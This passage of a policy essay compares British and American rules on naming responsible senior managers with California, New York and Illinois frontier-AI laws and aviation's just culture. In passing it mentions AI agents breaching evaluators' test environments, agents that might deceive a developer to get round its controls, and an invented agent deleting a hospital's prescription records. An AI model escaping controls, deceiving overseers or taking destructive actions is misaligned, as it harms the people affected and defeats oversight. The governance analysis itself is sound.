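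Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name the responsible person in advance. Two regulators run it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Insurers joined in December 2018 and other financial firms a year later, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*.

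### How the British regime works

The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, excuses similar to those Thompson describes.

Each senior manager at a bank now needs a regulator's approval and has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she personally manages. The regulators also prescribe responsibilities that the bank must give to somebody. If it moves one to a different manager, it should send the FCA a revised statement. This makes it hard for the bank to claim after a scandal that the job belonged to nobody, or to somebody who has since left.

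Senior managers also have a "duty of responsibility". Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps* lists what the FCA must prove to discipline someone under it:

- misconduct occurred at her firm;
- she was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which it occurred;
- she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it or stop it.

Under the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, the regulator has to show that a senior manager fell short of what a person in that position could reasonably be expected to do. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the Senior Managers Regime began.

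This is a negligence standard, so a manager isn't automatically to blame when something goes wrong. She can delegate, but according to Simmons & Simmons' *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, the FCA considers whether delegating was reasonable, whether she chose someone competent and senior enough for the task, and whether she supervised them. In *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, the FCA also expects stronger controls and monitoring from a business that chooses to enter high-risk areas. By that reasoning, an executive responsible for hacking tests on models with their safeguards removed would have to monitor those tests much more closely than ordinary product tests.

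A senior manager can go to prison only for a far worse fault. She must have made a decision that she knew might cause the bank to fail, her conduct must have been far below what one could reasonably expect, and the bank must have failed.

### What the regime has achieved

The regulators have finished very few cases. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him over a misleading letter that Barclays had sent to the FCA. Both cases concerned his own actions, so the regulators had little need for a statement of responsibilities to identify him.

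The case of the bank TSB is closer to a failure of safety practice. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which malfunctioned and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Sabis, a company in the same group, had built the system and was to run it. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB had adequate assurance that Sabis was ready. Under a similar regime for AI developers, somebody at Anthropic would have had to explain what she had done to check that Irregular's test environment was sealed.

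(The regulators fined both men for breaking conduct rules, which overlap with the duty of responsibility.)

There have been only a handful of cases in about ten years. The PRA regards the regime as mainly a supervisory tool and accepts that cases take a long time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). This is a fair defence up to a point, because a supervisor who is worried about a bank's computers knows whom to call, and the call may prevent a disaster that would have led to a case. But managers can also see how few cases there are, and may conclude that they are unlikely ever to face one.

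The main evidence on behaviour comes from the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that around 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the survey covered 120 firms, less than a tenth of the total.

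The sample was small, but a bigger problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator about its own rules. They were also reporting an impression, and the survey couldn't show whether the rules had led banks to harm fewer customers. The survey is some evidence that managers took their duties more seriously, but weak evidence that the regime prevents failures.

### The American rule for responsible officers

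American law sometimes holds a senior person liable without proof of intent. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses, wrote to him, and found them again when they returned. Park said he had asked his deputies to deal with the problem and trusted them to do so. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for a minor offence under food law, with a fine of $250. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he hadn't done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. This is stricter than the British rule, under which sensible delegation and supervision can be a complete defence. A conviction under *Park* is therefore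 weaker evidence that the officer deserves moral blame.

### What AI law requires

No American AI law works like either of these. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House.

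| | Who has the duties and pays the penalties | Protection for staff who report concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company, up to $1 million per violation | Yes, mainly for safety staff | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company, up to $1 million at first and $3 million for each later violation | None in the Act itself | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
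| Illinois, SB 315 | The company, with the same limits as New York | Yes, much like California's | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | The companies that signed, with no penalties | None that a court could enforce | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary |

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer can be fined for breaking its own rules, which makes the framework legally enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

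The framework must describe "internal governance practices", but California doesn't say that any particular person must approve a release. Directors and officers receive a summary of staff concerns at least once a quarter, with no stated duty to act on it. (It would still be useful evidence in a claim that directors had neglected their duty of oversight.)

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and every large developer to name three contacts. The main contact's stated job is to receive inquiries, so New York won't learn from these disclosures who decided to skip a test.

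The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to the British approach. It requires a yearly independent audit, which must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety rules. Neither of the other states requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Even if an auditor reported that nobody was in charge, or that the person in charge had no real power, the penalty would still fall on the company.

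The Associated Press reported that the White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee would give directors a defined job, but nobody can force a company to honour the accord.

All three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The definition is narrow enough that the Hugging Face breach may not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. It might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

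### Who is protected for speaking up

California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a strong protection because employers can usually find some other reason for a dismissal.

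SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps, though. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. It also notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a developer of this size, although the employee can sue for damages. Contractors aren't covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill protected them and set a maximum penalty of $10 million for violations by developers.

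The law also limits whom an employee can tell. The list includes the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law wouldn't obviously protect a researcher dismissed for being too frank with one. It doesn't protect evaluators' own staff either, although the Irregular breaches show that they may be the first to see a problem.

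New York removed staff protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The removal matters less than it might seem because the state's general whistleblower law is in some ways broader than California's. The Institute for Law & AI explains that New York's law covers contractors and dangers well short of a catastrophe.

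### The missed safety test again

Suppose the invented developer whose agent deleted a hospital's prescription records had assigned its duties in advance. The head of safety would have to sign a list of every required test, with each marked as passed, failed or not run. The product executive would have to sign to confirm that she had read the list and judged the release safe as a whole. Either could refuse, and only the chief executive could overrule a refusal, in writing and with reasons. The board's safety committee would get a copy of that decision before the model was released.

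After three weeks, the head of safety would have had to write "not run" beside the test for destructive actions. She could then have refused to approve the release, and the product executive could have moved the date. If the chief executive had overruled them, her reasons would be important evidence of how much she was at fault. "Agents sometimes delete data, but we can't lose three weeks" would be evidence of recklessness. "We tested an almost identical model last month" would suggest negligence at most, and perhaps a reasonable mistake. If the head of safety had marked the test as passed when nobody had run it, she would bear most of the blame.

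The second signature also helps with the release that three team heads privately doubted, because someone now has to answer the question the old form left out.

Over several releases, these records would also show the company's settled practice. The organisation's intent therefore still matters when people are named in advance, and naming them produces better evidence of it.

Requiring people to sign off on a list of tests would still miss some problems, because nobody has to sign for a test that isn't on the list. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it launched its GPT-4o update. Somebody should therefore be responsible for keeping the list up to date. People may also sign without reading, especially if nobody has ever refused to sign.

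### Scapegoats, and people who won't take the job

A company could give the title to somebody who has no power over the schedule and blame her when a test is missed, making her another of Elish's moral crumple zones. The British rule partly prevents this, because it holds her only to what a person *in her position* could reasonably have done. If she asked for more testers, was refused, and told the board, she has a good defence, and whoever refused her probably has a statement of responsibilities too. The fine on Abarca did not let TSB escape either, since the bank paid almost 600 times as much.

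A defence in front of a regulator isn't much comfort to someone who has already lost her job and reputation. It is better to give the duty to people who have the power to carry it out. If one executive runs the tests and another sets the release date, both need named duties.

The second objection is that capable people will refuse jobs that carry personal liability. A little evidence supports this. The PRA's evaluation found that the regime had reduced diversity in recruitment, according to DLA Piper, perhaps because firms preferred candidates who had held similar posts. Defenders can reply that managers are liable only if the regulator proves they acted unreasonably, and that it rarely tries to prove this.

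The reply is weaker for AI, because experts still disagree about how to test a new model, whereas bank regulators have long experience of what competent managers do. A careful person might reasonably fear that a regulator would judge her with hindsight. Published guidance would help, and so would judging her by what specialists knew at the time. A rule as strict as *Park* would make the problem much worse. Still, if a good candidate declines to be head of safety because she couldn't stop a launch, the board learns that the job may carry too little authority.

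### Just culture

The most serious objection to these rules is that people who fear blame hide their mistakes. Aviation has dealt with this problem longer than most industries, through what it calls a just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) as an atmosphere of trust in which people readily report safety problems but know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Organisations with a just culture punish recklessness and sabotage but not honest errors.

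Reason recommends a substitution test to decide whether an individual is to blame. The investigator asks whether another person with the same training, knowledge and situation might well have done the same. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, and the investigator should look at the situation. The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue in June might pass the substitution test, but an engineer who switched off an alarm because it annoyed him would not.

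Reason reported in the BMJ article *Human error* (2000) that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were judged blameless. If a rule punished every lapse, most of the people punished would therefore not deserve it, and their colleagues would learn to keep quiet about lapses.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, is more sceptical about the line between an honest mistake and negligence. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argues that somebody draws it afterwards, knowing how things turned out, rather than discovering it in the act itself, so it matters a great deal who draws it. The warning seems right, though it doesn't follow that every line is arbitrary. If the executive whose schedule a researcher criticised also decides whether the researcher was careless, staff have good reason not to trust the result.

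Denmark offers the best-known evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their errors confidentially and without punishment, except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, says the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

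These figures show that people report more when reporting is safe. They don't show that this reduced accidents, because aviation was improving in many other ways. But an organisation can't fix a problem it hasn't heard about, as OpenAI found before the Hugging Face breach.

A just culture is compatible with named duties, as aviation shows. European rules require each airline to appoint an accountable manager, who must have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its operations and carry them out properly. The protection given to pilots who report mistakes does not extend to a manager who ignores many such reports.

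An executive still has a reason to discourage people from sending her written warnings if those warnings can later count against her. Staley's attempt to identify an anonymous letter writer shows that senior people don't always welcome bad news. A regulator can weaken this incentive by treating a lack of reports as a warning sign too. An executive who is responsible for thousands of dangerous tests and has received no reports of trouble should have to explain how she knows there wasn't any.
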